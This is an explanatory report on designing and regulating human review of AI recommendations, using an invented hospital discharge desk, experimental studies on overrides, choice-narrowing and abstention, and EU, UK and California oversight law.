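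The invented hospital could test for shared mistakes by giving the same 50 files to ten nurses, five with the AI and five without, and planting errors in some of the AI's recommendations. If the nurses with the AI agree with each other more often when its recommendations are correct, the AI may be making care more consistent. If they also accept the same planted errors, asking one of them to check another's work will add little protection.

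## Deciding how much discretion to leave

At the invented discharge desk, Team B's patients would have been better off if the nurses had been unable to change plans. Other patients lost out because the AI left a suitable plan off the screen, which gave the nurses too little choice. How much freedom reviewers should have depends on how well they and the AI each judge cases, and on what a mistake does to the person concerned.

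In experiments, people often override AI advice badly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice in 75 per cent of trials, and overriding it was more than twice as likely to add an error as to fix one. In one condition, participants followed correct advice in 50.8 per cent of all trials and overrode wrong advice in 10.9 per cent, so they were right about 62 per cent of the time. Accepting all the advice would have made them right 75 per cent of the time. Even in the condition where they followed correct advice most often, they were right only about 67 per cent of the time. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) similarly concludes from older research that both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in harmful ways.

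### Removing the actions the AI rates lowest

One response is to let people choose, but only among actions the AI considers good. Straitouri and colleagues built a system that does this in three steps:

1. The AI gives every possible action a score.
2. The system rescales the scores so that the worst action gets 0 and the best gets 1.
3. It keeps every action whose score lies within a margin, ε, of the best. The person must pick one of these and cannot choose anything else.

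If ε is 0, only the AI's favourite remains and the person has no choice. If ε is 1, every action remains and the person chooses as freely as without the AI. (The system also adds a small random amount to every score except the best, so an action just outside the margin sometimes gets in.)

The table applies this to four plans at the invented desk, leaving out the random amount.

| Plan | AI's score | Rescaled score | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 1 |
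|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days of home care | 90 | 1.00 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 10 days of home care | 87 | 0.94 | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 20 days of home care | 75 | 0.70 | Removed | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Rehabilitation clinic | 40 | 0.00 | Removed | Removed | Removed | Kept |

The number of plans varies from patient to patient. If the 10-day and 20-day plans had scored 88 and 86, a margin of 0.1 would have kept three plans instead of two. The menu is therefore longer when the leading plans have similar scores, which is when a nurse's opinion is most likely to help.

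Rescaling makes every score depend on the worst one, so adding a useless plan can have the odd effect of bringing another plan within the margin. With a margin of 0.2, the 20-day plan in the table is excluded. If the hospital added a fifth plan with a score of 0, the 20-day plan's rescaled score would rise to 0.83, and it would be included.

The margin also stops a nurse from acting on information the AI doesn't have. A margin of 0.1 rules out 20 days even if that information makes it the right choice.

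#### Finding the best margin

Nobody knows in advance which margin works best, so Straitouri and colleagues search for it by trial. They treat the search as a bandit problem, like finding the best-paying slot machine by playing several. Their method splits the range from 0 to 1 into halves and tries the midpoint of each, 0.25 and 0.75. It discards a half if its results are too far below the best, splits what remains, and repeats with more trials at each new midpoint.

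This works because the random amount in the scores guarantees that a small change in the margin changes the average result only slightly, so we can also learn about 0.24 and 0.26 from a trial at 0.25. The range runs from the AI deciding alone to the person deciding alone, so the best margin should do at least as well on average as either.

#### The wildfire game

Straitouri and colleagues tested the system with 1,600 online participants, who each played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles, and at each turn the player chose one burning tile to put out, trying to save as much forest as possible. The system greyed out the burning tiles that fell outside the margin.

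The best margins were between 0.08 and 0.12. At those settings, players did 29.65 per cent better than people who could choose any burning tile, and 2.31 per cent better than the AI playing alone. The AI alone would have achieved roughly nine-tenths of the first improvement. The remaining tenth is notable because people improved on an AI that was much better at the game than they were, without having to work out when to trust it.

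The evidence comes from one toy game, as Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge, and the AI was stronger than the players. If reviewers are stronger than the AI, a good search would settle on a wide margin and narrow their choices very little. The AI also based its scores on the same map the players saw, whereas a nurse may have learned something from the patient's family that the AI doesn't know.

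Searching for the margin would also be harder in a hospital. A game produces a score within minutes, but a hospital may not learn for weeks that a plan was inadequate. Testing very small margins would mean giving some patients a plan that no nurse could change.

#### How many exclusions are too many?

The desk's earlier figures give a rough limit on how far to narrow. Nurses matched the clinicians' choice in 60 per cent of cases with all ten plans, and in 84 per cent with a short menu that included that choice. If *x* is the exclusion rate, narrowing increases the number of matches as long as

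(1 − *x*) × 0.84 > 0.60

which requires an exclusion rate below about 29 per cent. The desk's overall rate is 18 per cent, so its short menu helps on average.

But for patients who live alone, the exclusion rate is 60 per cent. If the other two percentages hold for them, nurses would match the clinicians for only about 34 per cent of these patients with the short menu and 60 per cent with the full list. The hospital could keep the short menu for most patients and show all ten plans for those who live alone.

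### One, two, four or six actions

Narrowing people's options also affects how they feel about their work, which may eventually influence how well they do it. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos that ended in an emergency, such as a low battery or an obstacle. The screen then showed six actions, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six selectable or greyed out all but four, two or one.

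Participants who could select only one action made more correct decisions than any other group, and they decided faster. This was almost inevitable, because the correct action was always selectable in the nine rounds that counted, so these participants only had to click it before time ran out. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions.

Participants with one action also felt less autonomous than those in every other group, and found the task less meaningful than those with two or six did. Both gaps grew over the ten rounds, even though the interaction lasted only about ten minutes. The number of actions had no detectable effect on how much people enjoyed the task, but such a short session may not show how a nurse would feel after years of this work.

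Among participants who had a choice, each additional point on a seven-point scale of felt autonomy was associated with a rate of correct decisions about 5 percentage points higher. Feeling in control may have helped them concentrate. But participants learned after every round whether the drone had crashed, so doing well may instead have made them feel more in control.

The accuracy result depends entirely on a reliable AI, because a person with only one selectable action can be right only as often as the AI is. Faas and colleagues point out that near-perfect recommendations are unusual, and that the benefit of restricting choices will be less clear when the correct action is sometimes missing.

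In the study, two actions were enough to restore most of the sense of autonomy, and four or six added little. Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this with pseudo-choices, which make people feel free but let them change only things that hardly matter. If the invented desk offered 10 and 11 days of home care, its nurses might report that they felt in control while patients who needed 20 days couldn't get them. This problem would show up in the exclusion rate but not in a staff survey.

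People who have too little control may also take it back covertly. Faas and colleagues cite a case study in which loan officers, who could only enter data and pass on an AI's decision, began manipulating the data to influence the result. Polish caseworkers did much the same. If corrections to patients' data become more frequent after a hospital shortens its menu, the menu may be too short.

### Limiting the number of overrides

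An organisation can instead leave every action available but limit how often people may depart from the recommendation. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested this with 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company with more than 59,000 machines and about 4,000 products. An AI there decides how much of each product to put in each machine. The researchers randomly divided the workers into three groups. One group could not override the AI, one could override it freely, and one could make at most two downward overrides (reductions in the recommended stock) per machine.

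| Group | Stock, compared with no overrides | Sales, compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two downward overrides per machine | 1.28% lower | No loss |

Workers with unlimited overrides cut stock that customers would have bought. Those with a limit still achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in stock without losing sales, because they chose better products to override. So the workers had useful information that the AI lacked, but they acted on weak hunches as well as good ones. Experienced workers and products whose sales were still growing were among those with the largest gains.

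A limit on overrides improves selection because workers have to choose which cases to use them on. Without a limit, a worker overrides whenever it seems slightly better than accepting the recommendation. A worker who has only two overrides and uses one on a doubtful case can't use it on a stronger case.

The desk's figures can illustrate this. Suppose a nurse is tempted to override six plans whose chances of being wrong are 90, 80, 50, 40, 30 and 20 per cent. As before, a justified override corrects the error five times in six, and overriding a good plan always introduces an error.

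| | All six overrides | The best two |
|---|---|---|
| Expected overrides of wrong plans | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Expected errors corrected | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Expected errors introduced | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Net effect of review | 0.3 more errors | 1.1 fewer errors |

The limit leads to better choices only if the nurse can tell the strong cases from the weak ones. A nurse who picked two of the six at random would still introduce slightly more errors than they corrected. The excess would be smaller than with all six, but only because the nurse overrode fewer recommendations.

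#### Why a limit is dangerous when cases are people

A vending company cares about total sales, so it can accept one badly stocked machine if the others do well. But a patient with the wrong plan does not benefit from the nurse correcting other patients' plans.

The harm would also be frequent. The AI at the invented desk makes just over two errors a day. If those errors fall at random, it will make three or more on about 37 per cent of days, which is more than the desk can correct if it may override only twice a day. Even if the nurses caught every error and never wasted an override, about 225 patients a year would get a plan that the nurses knew was wrong but were not allowed to change.

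Real nurses would use their overrides less efficiently than this. A nurse who finds a doubtful plan in the morning doesn't know whether worse ones will follow, and may save an override for a worse case that never comes.

Such a limit may also conflict with a duty to correct each wrong decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through apps, such as delivery services. If a decision that an automated system made or supported infringes a worker's rights, the company must correct it within two weeks, or pay compensation if it cannot do so. The duty applies to every such decision, however many the company has already corrected.

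An organisation can get some of the benefit of a limit on overrides without blocking any corrections. For example, after a nurse's second override of the day, any more could still take effect immediately, but a colleague would review them the next morning. The nurse would have a reason to reconsider a weak case, and the third patient with a wrong plan that day would still get the right one. The hospital can check whether the review discourages justified overrides by comparing the share of planted errors that nurses catch before and after their second override of the day.

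### Withholding the recommendation in uncertain cases

An AI can withhold its recommendation when it is unsure. In the model by McLaughlin and Spiess, this helps because the reviewer learns that the case is a close one and no longer fears blame for going against a recommendation.

Both effects appear in their example in which the reviewer and the machine each have one number. Suppose the machine now recommends the risky action when its number is in the lowest third, recommends the safe action when it is in the highest third, and otherwise makes no recommendation. With the penalties of 6 and 2 used earlier, the average loss from mistakes falls from 0.23 to about 0.14. Without penalties it falls less, from about 0.19 to 0.125, so withholding some recommendations helps more when reviewers are afraid to disagree.

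McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that a machine with this third option can always be set up so that decisions are at least as good as those of the person or the machine alone. But they assume that the reviewer understands exactly what it means when the machine makes no recommendation, and real reviewers may not.

#### How clinicians read silence

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 259 hospital clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). The clinicians read case files of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. They first worked without AI. Then one group saw the AI's prediction for every condition. For the other group, a message that the model deferred to them replaced any prediction that was likely to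 mislead. The table covers the predictions the system would withhold, nearly all of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Many clinicians seem to have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have paid more attention to the conditions for which they saw a prediction. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may be the more harmful mistake in these patients.

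The 78 clinicians who had already used AI tools at work missed only slightly more treatments when the AI made no recommendation than when they worked without it. The other 181 accounted for almost all of the increase, so practice with AI tools might solve the problem. But the two groups also differed in age and profession, and the study was too small to separate these influences.

A real system would also choose less accurately when to withhold its advice. Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to decide what to withhold, whereas a hospital's AI would have to estimate its own reliability.

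#### Side effects of an AI that sometimes says nothing

Withholding an AI's advice on some decisions can change how people treat its advice on others. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight financial decisions. The AI advised one group on all eight and withheld its advice from the other group on two of the first six. On the last two decisions, people who rated their own financial skills highly accepted the advice 53.3 per cent of the time if the AI had earlier withheld advice, compared with 38.2 per cent if it had always advised. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower if the AI had earlier withheld advice (68.1 against 73.4 per cent), though that difference could be due to chance.

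Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase to relief, since confident people find it tiring to keep comparing an AI's advice with their own view. The AI's advice in this experiment was always good, so accepting more of it was an improvement. At a hospital, experienced nurses who became more receptive might also accept more wrong plans. Planting errors in the cases where the AI still makes a recommendation would show whether they do.

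Withholding recommendations can also affect some groups more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that when an AI withholds some recommendations, some people get a decision made with AI help and others do not. AI systems tend to be least certain about groups that are rare in their training data, so members of those groups get unaided decisions more often. This can widen differences in accuracy between groups. A hospital should therefore report how often its AI withholds a plan for each group of patients, and how many errors remain in those cases.

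A more elaborate approach is to adapt the help to the person. Harvard's engineering school reports on a system by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that chooses whether to show a recommendation, give only a partial explanation or withhold its answer. The choice depends on how skilled the person seems, how much they enjoy thinking problems through and how confident the AI is. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people choosing exercise programmes for fictional patients were more accurate with this system than with one that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. But the system learns which kind of help works from feedback on many decisions, and the invented desk rarely finds out for certain which plan was right.

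When the AI's recommendation is the default action, withholding it creates another problem. If the AI preselects no plan and the nurse doesn't get to the case by 5 p.m., some other default has to apply. If that default is the standard five days of home care, the least certain cases would be at the greatest risk. The desk should withhold a plan only if it also extends the deadline or gives the case to someone who has time for it.

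### Asking for reasons when people agree

Many workflows require a written reason for overriding a recommendation but not for accepting it, which makes accepting easier. Requiring a reason for both removes this difference. In the threshold example, the burden of overriding moved the nurse's threshold away from 0.25. If accepting carries the same burden, the two cancel out and the threshold returns to 0.25.

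Written reasons can also reduce the imbalance in scrutiny afterwards. McLaughlin and Spiess observe that people who evaluate a judge's reasoning usually know how the case turned out, and that this may influence their opinion even though they are not supposed to consider it. If only overrides come with a written explanation, evaluators have reasoning to criticise only in those cases.

If each reason takes one minute to give, asking for one in all 10,000 cases at the invented desk would take about 167 hours a year. Asking in a random fifth of cases would take about 33 hours and would still treat both choices equally, as long as acceptances and overrides are equally likely to be sampled.

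It is less certain whether this makes people think harder. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several ways to support people making decisions with an AI, including questions asking them to reflect on its suggestion. The questions led participants to examine the AI's reasoning more critically, but participants still tended to follow its suggestions when they were wrong. Showing how confident the AI was seemed to help people more in telling good suggestions from bad.

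Giving reasons may also become a formality. In the trial with 50 analysts, most repeated the agent's arguments as their own. If nurses' reasons start to resemble the AI's summary of the case, or the same sentence appears under dozens of patients, the form is taking up time without improving review. The clearest sign would be that nurses catch the same share of planted errors after the hospital introduces the form as they did before.

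### Asking about plans instead of single steps

When an AI carries out a task in many steps, an organisation can ask a person to approve the plan at the start instead of each step. The person then gets fewer requests. People also seem more willing to disagree with a plan, since Claude Code's users reject its plans far more often than its individual commands. A plan also includes choices that don't appear in the final recommendation, such as which farms an estimate covers.

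A sound plan can contain a harmful step, and a person who has approved the plan may never see that step. Some evidence suggests that deciding in advance protects people less well than answering requests as they arise. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Some participants wrote four rules in advance about what the agent could do, while others answered a request before each action.

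In the first randomised sample, the rules blocked less of this overreach than the step-by-step requests did, by 25 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain. With step-by-step requests, participants still approved 40 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw.

Rules also differ somewhat from plans, because a rule has to cover situations its author hasn't thought of, while a plan describes one specific task. Still, the result is a reason not to treat initial approval as permission for everything that follows.

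A workable compromise is for the system to ask for approval of the plan and again before any step that nobody can undo. At the invented desk, a nurse might approve "home care for two weeks, then a check-up" without confirming each visit, but the system would ask again before it gave up the patient's place in a rehabilitation clinic. Testers can check this by planting a wrong step in an otherwise good plan. If nurses stop bad plans but almost never stop bad steps, the system should ask about more of the steps.

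### Protecting people who override

A reviewer who may lose their job for disagreeing with the AI has little practical power to override it. Liz Ortega, a member of California's State Assembly, told Capitol Weekly that health workers face a "double bind" because they are blamed if they follow an AI that is wrong and risk retaliation if they override it.

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires companies to give the people who oversee automated decisions the training and authority to override them, and protects those people from dismissal and discipline for doing their job. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill that went to committee in October 2025, would protect the judgement of health professionals who override an AI.

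Ortega's bill, AB 2575, would forbid retaliation against health workers for either overriding the AI or complying with it, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. It would also prevent a company that developed or used the AI from escaping liability by arguing that a worker should have overridden it. This liability rule matters when AI plans take effect by default at 5 p.m., because a hospital could otherwise blame a nurse for not overriding the wrong ones.

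It makes sense for the law to protect nurses whether they follow a recommendation or override it. If it protected only overrides, a nurse in doubt might override just to be safe, and this would harm patients at a desk where most recommendations are right.

Legal protection can remove only part of the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, because a ban on dismissal doesn't prevent a malpractice claim, a critical remark from a head nurse or the nurse's own regret. If legal protection halved the penalty for wrongly overriding a safe recommendation from 6 to 3, the nurse's threshold would rise from 0.10 to about 0.14, still well below the 0.25 that serves patients best.

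Protection might also shelter careless reviewers. An organisation can reduce this risk by protecting decisions made in good faith on the facts available, while still discussing mistakes with the team. To judge the effect, it should measure override precision as well as the number of overrides. If nurses override twice as often but precision falls from 60 to 40 per cent, below the desk's break-even point of 55 per cent, the additional overrides are hurting patients. If nothing changes, fear probably was not holding the nurses back.

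### Combining the choices

These measures differ in how much damage they can do if adopting them proves to be a mistake. Protecting reviewers and asking for reasons in both directions take no power away, so an organisation can introduce them early and drop them if they don't help. Narrowing and limits on overrides do take power away, and the people they harm may be hard to find afterwards, because the log will show only that the reviewer accepted the recommendation. An organisation should therefore measure exclusion rates and override precision before adopting either.

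A system can also narrow the choices without blocking the rest. The wildfire system made the other actions impossible to choose, but a desk could show a short menu and keep the full list one click away, without requiring a senior nurse's signature. Some nurses would use the full list badly, so the average result might be slightly worse than with a strict menu, but a nurse who knew why a particular patient needed a hidden plan could still choose it.

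At the invented desk, the evidence supports a short menu for most patients, the full list for those who live alone, and no fixed limit on overrides. If nurses there override as badly as Team B did, the hospital should first find out why. They may need training, or information about which of their past overrides were wrong. Until their precision improves, a colleague could check each override before the order goes out.

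| Choice | Use it when | Avoid it when | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all actions open, with unlimited overrides | Overrides correct more errors than they introduce | Overrides still do net harm after training | The net effect of review is negative |
| Keep only actions within a margin of the best | The AI judges better than the reviewers, and exclusion rates are low in every group | Reviewers often know important facts the AI lacks | Experts' choices are often missing for one group; reviewers alter the data |
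| Limit the number of overrides | Only the total result matters, and reviewers can pick out their strongest cases | Each case affects a person's health, income or rights | Reviewers let known errors stand once they reach the limit |
| Withhold uncertain recommendations | The AI can identify its doubtful cases, and someone has time to decide them | The case would fall back on a poor default | Reviewers miss more needs in those cases; one group meets silence more often |
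| Ask for reasons for agreement and disagreement | Overriding currently takes more work than accepting | Reviewers have no time to write anything meaningful | Reasons copy the AI's wording; the catch rate stays the same |
| Ask about plans, not single steps | Most steps are routine and easy to undo | Single steps can do lasting harm and nobody checks them separately | Reviewers stop bad plans but miss planted errors in single steps |
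| Protect reviewers who override or accept in good faith | Reviewers leave recommendations they doubt because they fear blame | The organisation would use it in place of time, training or authority | Override precision falls, or nothing changes |

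## What the law counts as human involvement

Legal rules use human involvement in two ways. In data protection law, it exempts a decision from the special rules for automated decisions. In the EU's AI Act, it is something the suppliers and users of high-risk systems are required to provide for. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a London public-sector technology office and a law firm, draws a similar distinction within UK law between human review as a factor in whether a decision is "solely automated" and human review as a compliance task in itself.

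### The EU's AI Act

The Act's oversight rules cover high-risk systems. These include AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and access to public services, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. A provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must enable the people who oversee it to:

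- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Overseers must have these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", but Article 14 does not generally require them to examine each case. This leaves room for what aviation researchers call management by exception, in which a recommendation takes effect unless someone objects. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. It requires management by consent, in which nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for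 purposes such as policing and border control.

Article 14 comes closest to regulating the fallback when it requires the stop button to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". The halt would hardly be safe if a nurse at the hypothetical discharge desk stopped the AI at five to five and a dozen patients went home without any plan.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. The article doesn't mention giving overseers enough time for each case, but a court might read "support" to include it.

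*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of duties, arguing that the focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of over-reliance, and that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. At the invented desk, the supplier could put a warning about automation bias in the manual while the hospital gave its nurses more cases than they could read. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how to provide or enforce the required oversight. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on these articles, and they may help.

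The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed. A private hospital that installed the desk's AI in 2027 and never significantly changed its design might never have to meet Article 14.

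### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented, and the organisation must provide safeguards. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

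The article doesn't define human involvement. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation's assessment of the risks to people's data should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

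#### When a score is already the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) examined the score that a reviewer receives. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the details secret, arguing that its customers made the actual decisions.

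The court disagreed, in four steps:

1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it is solely automated, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects.
2. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
3. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically.
4. The score affected the woman significantly because lenders draw strongly on such scores. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

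Calculating the score was therefore an automated decision, regardless of who signed the refusal. The court also wanted to close a gap. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would escape Article 22 by calling its work preparation, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not have the details.

The judgment's reach is less clear. The gap arose because three parties were involved, whereas the hypothetical hospital both runs the AI and employs the nurses, so a patient could ask the hospital for an explanation. But DataGuidance reports that, on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection regulator took the view that an AI's suggestions could count as decisions if they play a significant role in the outcome.

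The evidence in step four was about what happens after a bad score, which an overall override rate can hide. Suppose the nurses override 400 of 10,000 recommendations, or 4 per cent. If 300 of those overrides lengthen care for the 1,000 patients given the AI's shortest plan, the nurses changed 30 per cent of the recommendations most likely to hurt someone. The AI would be far less decisive for those patients than for patients overall.

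Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate omnibus that would amend the GDPR, including Article 22. But the digital-rights group EDRi reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise text from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appears to drop the changes to Article 22.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, until the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was the result of profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not qualify.

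Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation that makes a significant decision automatically must inform the person, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. Tighter limits remain for health data, where the organisation needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that requires or permits the decision.

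The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The invented desk would pass that test because a nurse always has until 5 p.m. to object. Parliament used different words for everyone else, which suggests that an unused opportunity to object is not meaningful involvement.

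More detail should come from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. Under its older guidance on AI, reviewers should interpret a recommendation, weigh it against other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The ICO published an updated draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and plans a statutory code of practice. Burges Salmon, in *Automated decision-making* (2026), expected the code later in the year. In November, a trade journal was still covering what to expect from the code.

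Many organisations misjudge whether their decisions count as solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions in recruitment, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* adds that many of these employers had described their tools as decision support. A sample of 30 is too small to estimate how common the mistake is, but it is easy to make when software removes applicants before a recruiter looks at any.

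### California's two tests

California's privacy regulator has written one of the most specific definitions of human involvement. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. Businesses that already use the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people beforehand, explain the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

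The rules apply only if the technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, actually analyse it in each case together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A second law, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has covered health insurers since January 2025. It followed lawsuits that accused insurers of letting algorithms decide when to stop paying for care. One of these algorithms, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care. Under the act, an AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and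 circumstances.

This restriction works in one direction, like the Spanish rule on risk levels. An insurer's software may approve a request for 20 days of home care without a human reviewer, but only a qualified person may cut it to 10. If an insurer ran the invented desk, this rule would allow a default that granted the doctor's request at 5 p.m. but not one that shortened it.

### Comparing the tests

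| Law | Must the person understand the output? | Have authority to change it? | Look at other information? | Leave a record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Must be able to interpret it | Yes | Not mentioned | System logs, for at least six months |
| GDPR, Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Must be competent to change the decision | Yes | Yes, all relevant data | The risk assessment should describe human involvement |
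| UK Act, with the ICO's older guidance | Yes, in the guidance | Yes, in the guidance | Yes, in the guidance | No record of each review in the Act's test |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No record of each review in the definition |
| California's health-insurance law | Must be competent in the clinical issues | Yes, the professional decides | Yes, the patient's history and circumstances | Insurers must give written reasons for a refusal |

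None of these laws sets a required override rate, and there is a good reason not to, since a quota could force reviewers to reject good recommendations. If a law required a 10 per cent override rate, nurses at the invented desk would have to override 1,000 of 10,000 recommendations. The AI is wrong in only 800 of those cases, so even nurses who caught every error would have to replace 200 good plans. None of the tests requires organisations to measure what share of the AI's errors their reviewers catch either, although that would be better evidence of oversight.

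The tests also don't cover cases where the AI narrows the options. California's privacy rules require a reviewer to consider other relevant information, but a nurse could read the whole file and still see only three plans. A patient could use the SCHUFA judgment to argue that removing seven of the ten plans was already a decision, because the AI does it automatically and from personal data, and the nurses depend heavily on the result if they hardly ever request a hidden plan. The hospital could answer that a senior nurse can restore any of the plans until 4 p.m. The patient's case would be stronger if the log recorded almost no such restorations.

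UK courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it. However, Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* reports that the ICO also proposes a broad meaning of "decision", so the same argument might work in the UK.

### The discharge desk at 5 p.m.

At the hypothetical desk, whether data protection law counts a human as involved can differ from one patient to the next. If a nurse studies the file and then keeps or changes the plan, a person has taken part in the decision. If the nurse clicks "approve" without opening the file, the approval is only a token gesture. If nobody opens the case before 5 p.m., no human has been involved.

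Suppose, as before, that the nurses have time to study one case in five. The other 8,000 patients a year would receive solely automated decisions based on their health data. The difference between 5 and 20 days of care very probably counts as a significant effect. In both the EU and the UK, the hospital would need explicit consent or a suitable legal basis for these decisions, as well as the safeguards. It would also need a log of which cases a nurse had studied.

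The right to contest a decision could be of little use in practice. The home-care company accepts no changes after 8 a.m., so a patient who learns of the plan at breakfast may be too late to change it. The hospital would then have to arrange extra care another way.

California's privacy rules exempt much medical information and most non-profit hospitals, but their definition of human involvement is still useful for assessing medical decisions. The nurse in the earlier example understands the output, has looked at other information and concludes that a patient needs 20 days of care, but can only choose a 12-day plan. The nurse has authority to change the decision, but not to make the change that the analysis supports.

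The desk would come closest to passing under the AI Act, because the nurse can disregard the recommendation and staff can reverse the order until the next morning. The list of abilities in Article 14 does not cover whether refusing all three plans leaves the patient with adequate care. That question falls under the Act's general aim of minimising risks to health.

The hospital could remove much of the legal risk by sending cases that no one has acted on by 5 p.m. to an evening clinician, or by using a plan that the patient's doctor chose at admission. That plan might be out of date, but a person would have chosen it for that patient.

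### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such rules can do harm even when agencies obey them. Green examined 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that staff keep their discretion, and others demand meaningful human input. The argument runs roughly as follows:

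1. Governments use human oversight to make risky algorithms acceptable.
2. Oversight can make them acceptable only if people notice errors and know when to override.
3. People mostly cannot do this.
4. The harm therefore continues, while the rule makes the algorithm look safe and shifts blame to front-line staff.

Green concludes that oversight rules legitimise flawed algorithms without fixing them.

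Good evidence shows that governments rely on oversight in this way. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions cites human involvement as a key safeguard when it uses algorithms to detect benefit fraud. Data protection law adds an incentive, because a decision with a genuine reviewer falls outside the special safeguards. If the reviewer is involved but ineffective, the person affected may lose the right to contest the decision under those rules and gain little from the review.

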